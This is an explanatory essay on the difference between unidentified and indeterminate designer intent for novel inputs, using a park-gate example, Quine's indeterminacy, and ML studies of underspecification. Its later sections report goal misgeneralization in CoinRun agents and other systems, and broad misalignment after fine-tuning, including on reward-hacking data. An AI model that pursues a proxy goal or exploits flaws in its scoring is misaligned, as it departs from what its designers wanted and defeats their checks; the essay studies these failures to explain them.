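# Unidentified and indeterminate intent: what a designer wanted on inputs outside the training data

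## Training examples, novel inputs and what a designer intends

A machine learning system learns from examples, but once in use it receives inputs unlike any of them. The designer's intent for such an input is unidentified if the designer wants one definite output but the training data do not reveal which. It is indeterminate if no fact about the designer, known or unknown, settles which output the designer wants. The two cases look alike from outside because the training data leave several outputs open in both, but only unidentified intent is due to missing information.

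### Learning from labels and from reward

In ordinary programming, a person writes the steps that turn an input into an output, but in deep learning, the method behind today's general-purpose AI systems, nobody does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers pass data through a neural network, which consists of layers of connected processing units. In its account, when the network makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, so that the network does better. The finished weights determine a function, a rule that assigns an output to each input.

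In supervised learning, every training input comes with a label that gives the right output. CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, consists of 60,000 small images, each with one of ten labels such as cat, ship or truck. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, give a smaller example in which a shopper at the Groningen market wants to predict from a mango's colour and softness whether it is good. The training examples are mangoes the shopper has already bought and tasted. Each mango is a point in a square, with colour along one side and softness along the other. A classifier is a function from inputs to labels, so here it selects the region of the square where mangoes count as good.

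Reinforcement learning replaces the label with a numerical score called the reward. The system acts, receives a reward, and changes to earn more of it. The reward may come from human judgments of the system's outputs or, for tasks such as mathematics and coding, from checking whether the answer is correct. Developers of large language models use all of these methods, after first training the model on a very large body of text.

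Reward leaves the same kind of gap as labels do, because it scores only what the system did in training situations. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order. During training, a second agent, marked red, visited them in that order, and the first agent learned that following it earned reward. The researchers then replaced the red agent with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The first agent followed that one too and collected negative reward. "Visit the spheres in the correct order" and "follow the red agent" had required the same movements throughout training, so the reward, although correct, could not distinguish between them.

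### What validation measures

A shopper needs a mango classifier to be right about mangoes that weren't in its training data. The theory of when learning carries over to new cases assumes that the training examples and the later cases are independent draws from the same probability distribution over pairs of input and label, called the training distribution. The true risk of a classifier *h* is the probability that *h*(*x*) differs from *y* for a pair (*x*, *y*) drawn at random from this distribution. A developer can't calculate the true risk directly, because the distribution is unknown, but can calculate the fraction of training examples that *h* gets wrong. A network can bring that fraction to zero by memorising the examples.

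Developers therefore keep some examples out of training and test the finished system on them. This method, called held-out validation, is a good test of performance on data from the same distribution as those examples. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, liken a successful result to a contract about the system's average performance on future data from that distribution, but not from any other.

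Distribution shift occurs when the inputs in use come from a different distribution from the training data. One form is covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the relation between input and correct label stays the same. Another is concept drift, in which that relation changes. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives the example of a word that once signalled a bad review and then becomes slang for something good.

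*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs while the conditional distribution of their true labels, P(*y*|*x*), stays the same as in training. This definition assumes that every new input already has a correct label, or at least a fixed probability for each label. The assumption is harmless for a blurred photograph of a cat. But if the correct output is whatever the designer wants, and the designer has never thought about inputs of that sort, it is unclear whether a correct label exists.

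An off-distribution input is an input of a kind that the training data never or almost never contained. Being new in its details is not enough, since nearly every input is. A new photograph of a cat matches no training image pixel for pixel, but it is still an ordinary case. The line is hard to draw for large language models because their training text covers so much. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by using a toy model trained only on TinyStories, a collection of machine-written children's stories. These stories should contain no misspellings, so the experimenters can add typing errors in measured amounts as a new kind of input.

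*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that large-scale pretraining generally improves robustness, but that some shifts still cause trouble, including very long inputs and conversations of many turns. Good behavior under one shift is also weak evidence of good behavior under another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) scored language models from the OLMo2 and OPT families on several shifted test sets over the course of fine-tuning. After they controlled for performance on familiar data, scores on two such sets could rise together or move in opposite directions, depending on the model.

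### Many functions, one set of examples

A training-consistent function is any function that gives the right output on every training example. There are always a great many of them. Suppose the shopper rates colour and softness on ten-step scales, which makes 100 kinds of mango, and has tasted 30 of them. Each of the other 70 can be good or bad without contradicting anything tasted, so there are 2 to the power of 70 training-consistent functions, more than a thousand billion billion. Most of them are absurd patchworks, but the tasted mangoes do not rule them out.

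Problems arise when two sensible functions both fit the training data. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) built such a case in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*. They trained 270 small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) to label strings of brackets true or false. Every true example had as many opening as closing brackets and was properly nested, as in "(())". Every false example met neither condition. A network could therefore label all the training examples correctly either by counting brackets or by checking the nesting. The two rules disagree on strings like "())(", which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but is not properly nested. The training set of a million strings contained no such strings.

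All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings. On strings where the counting and nesting rules disagree, some networks applied the counting rule almost without exception, others mostly applied the nesting rule, and a small third group labelled a string true if it began with an opening bracket. That last rule gets half of the false training examples wrong, so these networks must have applied it only to unfamiliar strings.

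Which rule a network learned depended on factors unrelated to brackets. Networks with one layer never learned nesting. Those with two or three layers could learn either rule, and changing the random seed, the number that fixes a network's starting weights and the order of its examples, was enough to make a difference. Weight decay, a common setting that keeps weights small, favoured counting in networks of one or three layers and nesting in networks of two. The task is artificial, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, and random variation probably matters less in large models. Even so, the researchers had to pick a rule to report accuracy on the disputed strings, and they picked nesting, though nothing in the million examples made it the right choice.

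More ordinary validation would not have helped. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) makes the general point that if several functions all do nearly as well as possible on the training distribution, a model's predictions on more samples from that distribution cannot show which function it has learned.

### An output for every input

Every learning procedure needs what machine learning researchers call an inductive bias, which restricts it to certain functions or makes it prefer some to others when both fit the data. Part of this bias comes from the architecture, the layout of the network, which limits the functions that any setting of the weights can express. In deep learning this limit is loose. Sterkenburg and colleagues recount a well-known experiment in which standard image networks were trained on pictures with random labels and fitted those labels almost perfectly. Since the same networks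 can fit nearly anything, much of the inductive bias comes from the training procedure. For example, in linear regression with at least as many features as examples, the usual training algorithm provably settles on the solution whose weights are smallest overall.

Researchers often describe such preferences as a preference for simplicity, which can make the result sound like the reasonable reading of the examples. Sterkenburg and colleagues are sceptical, because which of two functions is simpler depends on the language used to write them down, and they know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual function with success on new data. Even with such a theorem, linking simplicity to what the designer wanted would need a further argument.

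The function that training selects gives an output for every input in the right format, including inputs nobody considered, because a trained network is a fixed series of arithmetic operations. A clerk can set aside an unfamiliar form and ask about it, but a network can do the equivalent only if its possible outputs include a question or "I don't know". Training and architecture then determine when that output appears, as they do for any other output.

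Curve fitting is a simple example of the mechanism. *Extrapolating from neural network models* (2020) describes a network fitted to points on the parabola *y* = *x*². The network matched the parabola very well between the points but continued as a straight line beyond them. This happened because it used ReLU units, a popular component that passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A network of such units computes a function made of straight pieces, so its curve is straight past the last bend. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that the predictions of two-layer ReLU networks quickly become linear along any direction from the origin outside the range of the training data. Since the straight line results from the choice of units, it gives no information about what the person fitting the curve intended.

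Classifiers behave in the same way. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for and found many images that mean nothing to a human viewer but that a good image network labels with near certainty. One looks like television static, and the network labelled it a lion with 99.99% confidence. Whoever collected the lion photographs probably had no view about static. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) traces this kind of excessive confidence to the architecture. Classifiers built from ReLU units reach arbitrarily high confidence far from the data, whereas radial basis function networks, an older design, spread their confidence almost evenly over the labels there.

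Such outputs can be predictable. Across eight datasets, Kang and colleagues found that as inputs became less like the training data, predictions tended to move towards one constant value, close to the best guess a network could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, this is roughly the frequency of each label in training. They also trained networks to predict a payoff of +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With these payoffs, abstaining is the best choice without seeing the input, and the networks often abstained on unfamiliar inputs. The tendency did not hold for some inputs, including ones that an adversary had constructed to mislead the network, and Kang and colleagues do not claim to know in general when it holds. Even when it does, whether the network is suitably cautious depends on the payoffs that a person chose beforehand.

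### What "intended" refers to

If architecture and training procedure fix the output, it is a separate question whether that output is the one the designer intended, and "intended" has several possible meanings. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates six things an AI system might align with:

- instructions, taken as given
- expressed intentions, or what the person giving the instructions means by them
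- revealed preferences, as a person's behavior shows them
- informed preferences, or what the person would want if rational and well informed
- interests, or what is objectively good for the person
- values, or what the system morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it

What a person says can differ from what they mean, what is good for them and what is right. King Midas got what he literally asked for but not what he meant. A person can also mean exactly what they say and be wrong about what is good for them, or intend something wicked.

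For questions about training and novel inputs, the useful sense of intent is close to Gabriel's second, expressed intentions, but somewhat wider. The intended function, as used here, is the rule from inputs to outputs that the designer wants the system to follow, so far as there is one. It includes wishes the designer has never put into words. It leaves out interests and values, so a designer who wants a harmful system still has an intended function, and whether anyone should build that system is a separate question. Revealed preferences are better treated as evidence of intent than as intent itself, and for novel inputs they are weak evidence. As Gabriel points out, behavior shows what people prefer only in choices they face, and many different sets of preferences would explain the same behavior. Informed preferences raise a harder problem, since what a designer would want on reflection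 may differ from anything the designer wants now.

"The designer" is a simplification, because the people who build a system may want different things. Different companies sometimes handle different stages of the work, data workers curate the examples, and human raters supply judgments for the reward. Gabriel mostly considers one person directing one system, and it is sensible to treat the designer as one person too until disagreement within a team matters.

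The definition includes the words "so far as there is one" because a designer may have no intention about some inputs. Gabriel expects that systems will have to act in unforeseen situations in which no human operator has a well-formed intention. He cites the philosopher Michael Bratman, for whom intentions belong to larger plans that are typically partial, with people settling the outline and filling in the rest when they need to. Someone who intends to spend August in Italy may not yet intend to take any particular train. On that account, a gap in an intention is a normal feature of planning, and a system that acts before its designer has filled the gap has no intention to match on that point.

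The mango classifier can meet both problems. Suppose the sample contained no mangoes that were rock hard or nearly liquid. The classifier is then given a ripe mango that has been frozen, so it has the colour of a good mango but is rock hard. When asked, the shopper immediately says that it is fine and only needs to thaw. This suggests, but does not prove, that the shopper's idea of a good mango already covered the case and the sample failed to show it. The next mango is nearly liquid, so it is useless for slicing but would make excellent juice. Every good mango in the sample was good for both, so the shopper has never had to decide which use "good" referred to. The classifier labels both mangoes without delay. When a system meets a new input, its designer may already have an answer that the training data doesn't show, or may not have an answer yet.

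## Two different claims about a missing answer

The frozen mango and the nearly liquid one show roughly how a hidden answer differs from one that doesn't exist yet. A park gate with only two possible outputs shows the difference exactly.

### A gate and three rules

Suppose a town wants an automatic gate that keeps vehicles out of its park. The designer trains it on sensor readings from cars, buses and motorcycles, which the gate should refuse, and from prams and walkers, which it should admit. Every car, bus and motorcycle in the sample had a motor, made a noise and weighed over 100 kg, and the prams and walkers had none of these features. At least three sensible rules therefore fit all the examples: refuse anything with a motor, anything noisy, or anything over 100 kg.

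Then a silent electric car arrives. The motor and weight rules exclude it, but the noise rule admits it. The training data doesn't determine whether to admit the car, but the designer plainly wants to keep it out, so the noise rule is wrong.

The next case is a child in a small, quiet electric toy car, an example that goes back to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Even without the noise rule, the other two rules disagree, because the toy has a motor but weighs only about 20 kg. The designer never considered toys when planning the gate. Suppose also that nothing else about the designer settles the case, including the reasons for wanting a gate and any half-formed views about children's toys.

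| Rule | Silent electric car | Toy car | Fits what the designer wants? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse anything with a motor | refuse | refuse | yes |
| Refuse anything noisy | admit | admit | no |
| Refuse anything over 100 kg | refuse | admit | yes |

### The definitions

Let *V* be the set of training-consistent functions. Let *A* be the set of admissible completions, which are the full functions that agree with everything the designer's intent fixes. A full function gives an output for every input, including inputs the designer has no view on. For an input *x*, *V*(*x*) is the set of outputs that the functions in *V* give for *x*, and *A*(*x*) is the set that the functions in *A* give.

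If the training labels are right, every admissible completion agrees with them, so *A* lies inside *V* and *A*(*x*) lies inside *V*(*x*). As long as *A* isn't empty, there are three possibilities for any input:

- If *V*(*x*) contains one output, the training data already give the designer's answer.
- If *V*(*x*) contains several outputs and *A*(*x*) contains one, intent is unidentified at *x*.
- If *A*(*x*) contains several outputs, intent is indeterminate at *x*.

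At the park, *V* contains all three rules and *A* contains the motor and weight rules. For the silent car, *V*(*x*) is {admit, refuse} and *A*(*x*) is {refuse}, so intent is unidentified. For the toy car, both sets are {admit, refuse}, so intent is indeterminate. An input is a settled case if all admissible completions agree on it and an unsettled case if they differ. The silent car is a settled case, even though the training data aren't enough to tell how the designer would settle it.

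Working with only three rules is a simplification, and too short a list of candidates can make an unsettled case look settled. The park keeper's ride-on mower has a motor and weighs 200 kg, so both surviving rules ban it. But the designer may never have thought about mowers either, in which case a rule that bans cars and allows mowers is just as admissible. If the list instead included every possible function, the data would never settle any input outside the sample, as with the untasted mangoes.

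Wrong labels cause a separate problem, in which the data determine an answer but it is the wrong one. If a worker labels mobility scooters "refuse" when the designer wants to let them in, every training-consistent function refuses those scooters, and *A* no longer lies inside *V*.

The definition uses whole functions because a designer can care how two cases relate without having decided either one. For example, the designer may have no view on whether the gate should admit toy cars or toy tractors, but want it to treat them alike. Some admissible completions then admit both, and the others refuse both. A gate that admits toy cars and refuses toy tractors goes against the designer's intent, even though each output would be admissible by itself.

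Intent can also be partly hidden and partly missing for the same input. This requires at least three possible outputs, because two must remain in *A*(*x*) while *V*(*x*) contains another. Suppose a different gate can admit, refuse, or refuse and fine the owner. Its training data show fines for cars, plain refusals for bicycles and admission for prams. A toy car has a motor like a car, is steered by its rider like a bicycle, and carries a small child like a pram, so the data leave all three outputs open. Further evidence could reveal that the designer doesn't want to fine a family over a toy, but no evidence could reveal whether the designer wants to admit the toy or refuse it, because the designer hasn't decided.

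### What it would take to settle a case

Four kinds of addition could settle an open case, and each can succeed where the ones before it fail:

1. More data of the same kind may be enough. If every vehicle in a small sample happened to be red, "refuse anything red" would fit the examples, and a few more cars would eliminate it.
2. Some cases need labels on new kinds of input. Any number of extra petrol cars would leave the noise rule standing, but one labelled silent electric car removes it.
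3. Other facts about the designer can do the same work without a label. A memo that gives children's safety as the reason for the gate counts heavily against the noise rule.
4. The toy car needs a new decision, because by assumption there is nothing further to learn about what the designer wants.

The first three additions remove candidates from *V* and leave *A* as it was. A new decision changes *A* itself.

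A case's position on this ladder doesn't show how hard it is to resolve in practice. If a designer settles a case privately and dies without telling anyone, the answer existed but nobody can recover it. For the toy car, a phone call to the designer might be enough. The reply would then enter the training set as a label like any other, and a developer couldn't tell from the label whether the designer had reported an existing wish or formed a new one while answering.

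That difference matters when people judge the system's earlier behavior. Suppose the gate admits the toy car, which knocks over a walker, and the designer sincerely says that toys were never supposed to get in. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, warns that intentions are easy to reconstruct after the event, so people can describe almost any harmful result as unintended. He recommends judging a system against a target fixed beforehand, much as courts judge negligence by what someone could have known at the time. By that standard, the designer has made a new decision about toys, and admitting the car did not violate any earlier decision.

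### Situations that look similar

Indifference is the easiest state to confuse with indeterminate intent. Suppose the designer has thought about toy cars and doesn't mind whether they get in. Both outputs are then in *A*(*x*), just as they are for an undecided designer who has never considered the question, so counting outputs can't separate the two. We can distinguish them by letting intent assign each input a set of acceptable outputs. The indifferent designer's set is {admit, refuse}, while no fact settles whether the undecided designer's set is {admit}, {refuse} or {admit, refuse}. So intent counts as indeterminate only if several outputs remain and the designer hasn't accepted them all. A gate that tosses a coin satisfies the indifferent designer, but the undecided designer hasn't approved a coin toss and may find on reflection that the answer matters a lot.

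A designer can also deliberately leave a question to someone else, for example by telling the park's staff to use their own judgment about toys. That instruction settles who decides, so a gate that overrides the staff violates it. If the designer instead defers to an insurer's list of banned vehicles, the list settles the output, and someone who hasn't read it just doesn't know the answer.

Firm values can conflict. Suppose the designer insists that the gate keep motors out of the park and never shut out a disabled visitor, and then someone arrives in an electric wheelchair. If the designer ranks one demand above the other, there is an answer. If both are absolute, no function satisfies them, so *A* is empty and the intent is contradictory. Both outputs remain admissible, making the intent indeterminate, only if the designer treats the demands as considerations to weigh and has no view on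 their weights.

When a designer changes their mind or two designers disagree, there are too many answers. A designer who in March wanted skateboards excluded and in June wanted them allowed had a definite answer each time, so any claim about *A* needs a date. Two designers who disagree about skateboards also have an answer each. The team has no single intent until they agree on a way to combine their views, such as a vote. Questioning them would still reveal definite wishes, whereas in the case of the toy car there are none to find.

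A designer who doesn't know an action's consequences is missing a fact about the world. If the designer wants to refuse whatever is likely to injure walkers but doesn't know whether toy cars are likely to, accident records could supply the answer. Großmann imagines an AI system that helps a drug company improve a protein interaction. The work looks harmless until someone finds a pathogen that relies on a closely related interaction. The company may have had the same firm wish to avoid harm throughout but lacked a fact about pathogens.

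De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, describes a person who values smoking only because they wrongly think it barely affects their health. This person has one preference given their actual beliefs and another given accurate ones. Both preferences are definite, but De Font-Reaulx leaves open which one an AI system should follow.

### Quine's distinction and Chomsky's objection

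The philosopher W. V. Quine made a similar distinction between scientific theories, where the evidence can fail to settle which one is true, and translations, where he thought there is no fact about which one is correct. His example is a linguist who must translate an unfamiliar language using only the speakers' observable behavior. The linguist produces a manual that pairs foreign sentences with English ones. Quine argued that two manuals could both fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still give incompatible translations.

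Quine (1970), in *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation*, starts from physics. Past observations don't settle a physical theory, because a future observation may contradict it. Past and future observations together don't settle it either, because a relevant event may go unobserved. Quine holds that even all possible observations would fit some incompatible theories, say P and Q, so the evidence underdetermines the choice between them.

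Translation adds a second gap. Suppose we accept P and meet a foreign physicist whose reports of observations we can already translate. Those reports fit P and Q equally well, so we might be able to translate the physicist's theoretical sentences as stating either one, with about the same amount of awkward paraphrase. Asking the physicist wouldn't help, since we would have to translate the reply too. Quine doubts that there is any significant question about which theory the physicist really believes, and he denies that the answer is a hidden fact brain science might uncover.

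The linguist Noam Chomsky thought Quine was holding the study of language to a special standard. Physicists may tentatively adopt a theory that goes beyond their evidence, and he saw no reason why linguists may not. Chomsky (1969), in *Quine's Empirical Assumptions*, also points out that researchers postulate a speaker's dispositions to respond, on which Quine relies, from evidence, just as they postulate a grammar. On this objection, indeterminacy of translation is only the ordinary underdetermination of theories, and it threatens facts about meaning no more than it threatens facts about electrons.

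Quine (1968), in *Replies*, accepts that the two cases are alike as far as evidence goes. He says they differ once we take our best physics to be true and imagine having every truth about nature, observable or not. Those truths would settle any question about electrons but not, according to Quine, the choice between the two translation manuals, which "withstands even all this truth".

The same test separates the two cars at the park gate. Once every truth about the designer is counted, including unspoken wishes and brain states, there is one answer for the silent car. If there are still two for the toy car, intent about it is indeterminate. *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* states the general version for two incompatible accounts that fit all the same possible evidence, one of which is true. If some fact makes that one true and the other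 false, the evidence merely underdetermines the choice. If no fact does, the choice is indeterminate. Intent needs a looser version, because "the designer wants it in" and "the designer wants it out" may both be false for the toy car.

Applying the test requires a view about which facts count, and Quine's critics challenged him on this. According to *Semantic Indeterminacy and Scientific Underdetermination*, they argued that there are facts about meaning and that linguistics studies them. Quine's side replied that linguistics itself relies on the disputed notion of meaning.

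George (2014), in *Quine's Indeterminacy*, explains that the two sides talk past each other because they understand reference differently. If "this word refers to rabbits" described a hidden natural relation, as "this man is the child's father" does, then several hypotheses could fit all the behavior even though only one was right. Quine thinks that saying what a word refers to is only saying that a certain pairing of words belongs to a translation manual that works. If several manuals work equally well, no further fact makes one of them the right one. George notes that Quine assumes this view of reference more than he defends it, so Chomsky's objection is strong against anyone who doesn't share the view.

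A similar choice arises for intent. If "the designer wants toy cars out" describes a definite mental state, that state may exist even though it never shows in behavior. If the sentence only summarises how the designer acts and is disposed to act, and those dispositions fit both answers, then there is no further fact to find. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, Quine thought that most statements about what someone believes are true or false because of states of the person's nervous system, including dispositions that are never triggered. He made an exception for cases in which nothing in the person's nerves or possible behavior would determine the answer. A designer with definite wishes about cars and none about toys fits this exception.

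Quine's larger thesis, that the translation of whole sentences is indeterminate, has weaker support. He later called it a conjecture, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and the argument from physics has a gap. A good translation must preserve the links among a speaker's sentences as well as their links to observation, and perhaps only one translation manual can do both. Quine also wavered over whether to call two rival physical theories both true or only our own. If both are true, it is harder to say how physics differs from translation. Bostrom (1995), in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, finds no good argument on either side and guesses that the degree of indeterminacy is fairly low.

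Bostrom also distinguishes large-scale indeterminacy, in which whole systems of translation diverge, from small differences over things like borderline cases. The toy car example requires only the small kind. Someone can reject Quine's thesis about translation, think that "no vehicles" has a definite meaning for buses, and still accept that a designer never settled a question about toys.

### How two recent papers draw the line

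De Font-Reaulx separates two obstacles for an AI system that learns a person's values from behavior. The first is underdetermination. If a shopper named Ben takes a can of anchovies, he may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have mistaken the can. Prior knowledge helps, because if the system knows that Ben hates anchovies, a mistake becomes more likely. The second, which he calls the value generalization problem, would remain even if the system read every action correctly, because people care about many things they have never had a chance to act on. For example, de Font-Reaulx doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom but has never had to run from one.

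His solution is to infer some values from others. Someone who wants to avoid flu and believes that a vaccine helps will probably value the vaccine. In his formula, the value of an outcome is the value it has in itself plus the difference it makes to the expected value of other outcomes. Suppose the park designer gives an injured child a value of −1,000 and no injury a value of 0, and that admitting electric cars would raise the yearly chance of an injury from 1% to 5%. The added risk then contributes −1,000 × 0.04, or −40, to the value of admitting them. Even without a labelled example of an electric car, the system can infer that the gate should refuse them, unless the designer values the convenience of driving through the park at more than 40.

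Both obstacles are forms of missing information. De Font-Reaulx defines a value by how the person would judge an outcome on encountering it, which is why someone can value a thing they have never thought about. This definition assumes that there is one way the person would judge it. If toy cars would raise the chance of an injury only from 1% to 1.1%, the risk contributes −1, and the answer depends on whether a child's fun is worth more or less than 1 to the designer. The formula can't supply that number if the designer has never formed a view that determines it. His method is therefore promising for the silent car, but it doesn't help with a toy car about which the designer is undecided.

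Großmann divides the difficulty of specifying an alignment target into three problems. The normative problem is to decide what the target should be, given that people's values vary and conflict. The epistemic problem is to find out what people want and what effects actions will have. The dynamic problem is that the target changes over time, partly because AI systems may influence the preferences people later use to judge them.

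This scheme covers several of the look-alikes. Team disagreement is normative, ignorance of consequences is epistemic, and change of mind is dynamic. The toy car fits less well, because there is no hidden wish to discover, no second person to disagree with and no earlier view to change. It is closest to the normative problem, since someone has to choose, but Großmann's discussion of that problem is mostly about disputed values, and the toy car involves no dispute.

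Großmann concludes that alignment is not well defined. A wish can be definite even if it is hard to discover, so the difficulty of finding out what people want doesn't support this conclusion. Disagreement and change in what people want do support it for a whole society, although each person might still have a complete set of wishes at any moment. He grants that people can specify a target for a narrow task, explicitly or through examples. The park gate has a narrow task, one designer and correct examples, but its target still doesn't cover the toy car.

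## When intent is settled but the training data do not show it

The silent electric car was an invented example of unidentified intent. Researchers have produced real examples by training a system on data that fit two goals, then testing it where the goals call for different behavior. The best-known experiment uses a simple video game.

### A coin that was always in the same place

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game, CoinRun, to test how well agents handle levels they haven't played before. The agent's character starts at the far left of a level and a single coin lies at the far right, with obstacles in between. Hitting an obstacle ends the level. The agent earns reward only for collecting the coin.

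Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end had earned the same reward throughout training. This failure, in which an agent keeps its skills but pursues an unintended goal, is usually called goal misgeneralization.

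The designers clearly wanted the agent to reach the coin. They rewarded it only for that, so what it should do when the coin is moved was settled before training began.

The failure is hard to measure because an agent that runs right will often hit the coin by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* experiment on 50,000 test levels, and their agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude program that only moved or jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%. The difference of 3.63 percentage points could come entirely from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it while the coin was visible behind the agent. Armstrong and one co-author worked for a company, Aligned AI, and the paper presents a proprietary remedy. Its scoring differs from that of Langosco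 and colleagues, so the results aren't directly comparable.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent missed it far less often, and more random levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere. The new levels removed "go right" from *V*, the set of functions consistent with the training data, without any new decision by the designers. Later work, such as *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), selects training levels that help distinguish a goal from its proxies.

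It was harder to say what the agent had learned instead of "get the coin", because "move right" and "move to the wall" had also coincided in training. To separate them, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. But the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, so the critic and the part that chooses actions had apparently learned different wrong goals.

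In another experiment, where the intended answer is less obvious, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. They call this a failure only if the agent was meant to collect lines. A designer who had never thought about gems might have no view on whether colour or shape mattered. Intent would then be indeterminate, although the agent would behave the same way.

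### Equal in validation, unequal under stress

In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same kind of gap in production-grade systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data. This condition is looser than membership in *V* because it concerns average performance rather than agreement with every example.

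They trained the same system repeatedly, changing only something arbitrary, such as the random seed. They then gave the resulting models stress tests, which use specially chosen inputs to probe one aspect of behavior. A stress test might add noise to images, compare results across groups of patients, or change one detail of an input to see whether the output changes. In every area studied, models with equal validation scores differed on the stress tests.

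The differences between models are important evidence that the training data did not favour the wrong rule. If they had, identically trained models should all have gone wrong in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues describe a case where the data did favour the wrong rule. A network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the image didn't show, so the most accurate model on such data has to use the ink. More data of the same kind would only favour the unintended rule more strongly. In an underspecified problem, the data favour neither rule, and which one a model learns depends on accidents of training.

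These experiments predate today's large language models. Greater scale may help, but Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that it can't remove the problem entirely. A small network or stopping training too early can make a model fall short of its training objective, but a finite sample can change the objective itself by leaving out a relevant feature or making an irrelevant one look important. For example, a network that has seen insects only on leaves may fail to recognise one on an unusual background. They also point out that a great many predictors fit any finite sample, but this doesn't show how often training selects a bad one.

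### Language models

In 2022, Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as *x* + *y* − 3. Each example had two unknowns, and the model had to ask for their values before answering. Gopher then correctly handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when there were none, it still asked a pointless question, such as "What's 6?", before answering. The examples fitted both "ask about each unknown" and "always ask at least one question", but the researchers intended only the first.

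More recent results concern fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further for a particular use. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises research in which fine-tuning a language model on a narrow subject made it misbehave broadly. The datasets included harmful advice, unpopular aesthetic preferences and examples of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a scoring system). A dataset of harmful advice on one subject fits both "give harmful advice on this subject" and "be harmful in general". According to the same summary, even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) concerns a related failure, in which harmless fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep information within the settings where it belongs.

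These cases are closer to how companies use AI now, but they are weaker evidence about ambiguity than CoinRun. In CoinRun, anyone can list the two goals and check that training never separated them. A language model has already learned a great deal about other subjects before fine-tuning, so broad misbehavior may partly reflect damage to that earlier learning. Intent is also clearer in some of these cases than in others. A developer who fine-tunes a model for a harmless purpose clearly wants it to stay decent elsewhere, whereas researchers who train on harmful advice may be experimenting to see what happens. The bracket-labelling networks of 2025 gave a cleaner demonstration, but they were tiny.

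*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines a training environment as ambiguous between objectives *U* and *Ũ* if both have the same optimal policies (rules for what to do in each situation) on every training distribution. The paper proves that if *U* is the training objective and *Ũ* differs substantially from it, training may produce an agent that optimises *Ũ* on new distributions. The result doesn't show how likely this is.

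### Inferring a reward from behavior

The designers of CoinRun wrote the reward, whereas in inverse reinforcement learning the learner infers a reward that would explain someone's observed behavior. In their 2000 paper *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell worked out which rewards make a given policy optimal. There are always many, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all behavior optimal and so fits anything the learner could observe.

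More sensible rewards can also be indistinguishable. Suppose someone walks from home to the office every day and can go through the park or along the street. A reward received on the second step counts half as much as one received on the first. Here are two possible rewards for the walker:

| Step | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Home to park | 2 | 0 |
| Home to street | 0 | 2 |
| Park to office | 10 | 14 |
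| Street to office | 10 | 6 |
| **Total through the park** | 2 + 5 = 7 | 0 + 7 = 7 |
| **Total along the street** | 0 + 5 = 5 | 2 + 3 = 5 |

Under Reward 1, the walker enjoys entering the park. Under Reward 2, they prefer entering the street but get more from arriving at work through the park. Both rewards make the park route best by the same margin, so we can't tell which one the walker has, however many walks we observe.

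Reward 2 comes from Reward 1 by potential shaping. We give every place *s* a number Φ(*s*), which is zero where the walk ends, and add γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for each step from *s* to *s*′. The discount γ is one half in this example. Setting Φ to −4 for the park, 4 for the street and 0 for home and the office turns Reward 1 into Reward 2. The additions cancel along any complete route, so the choice of route stays the same.

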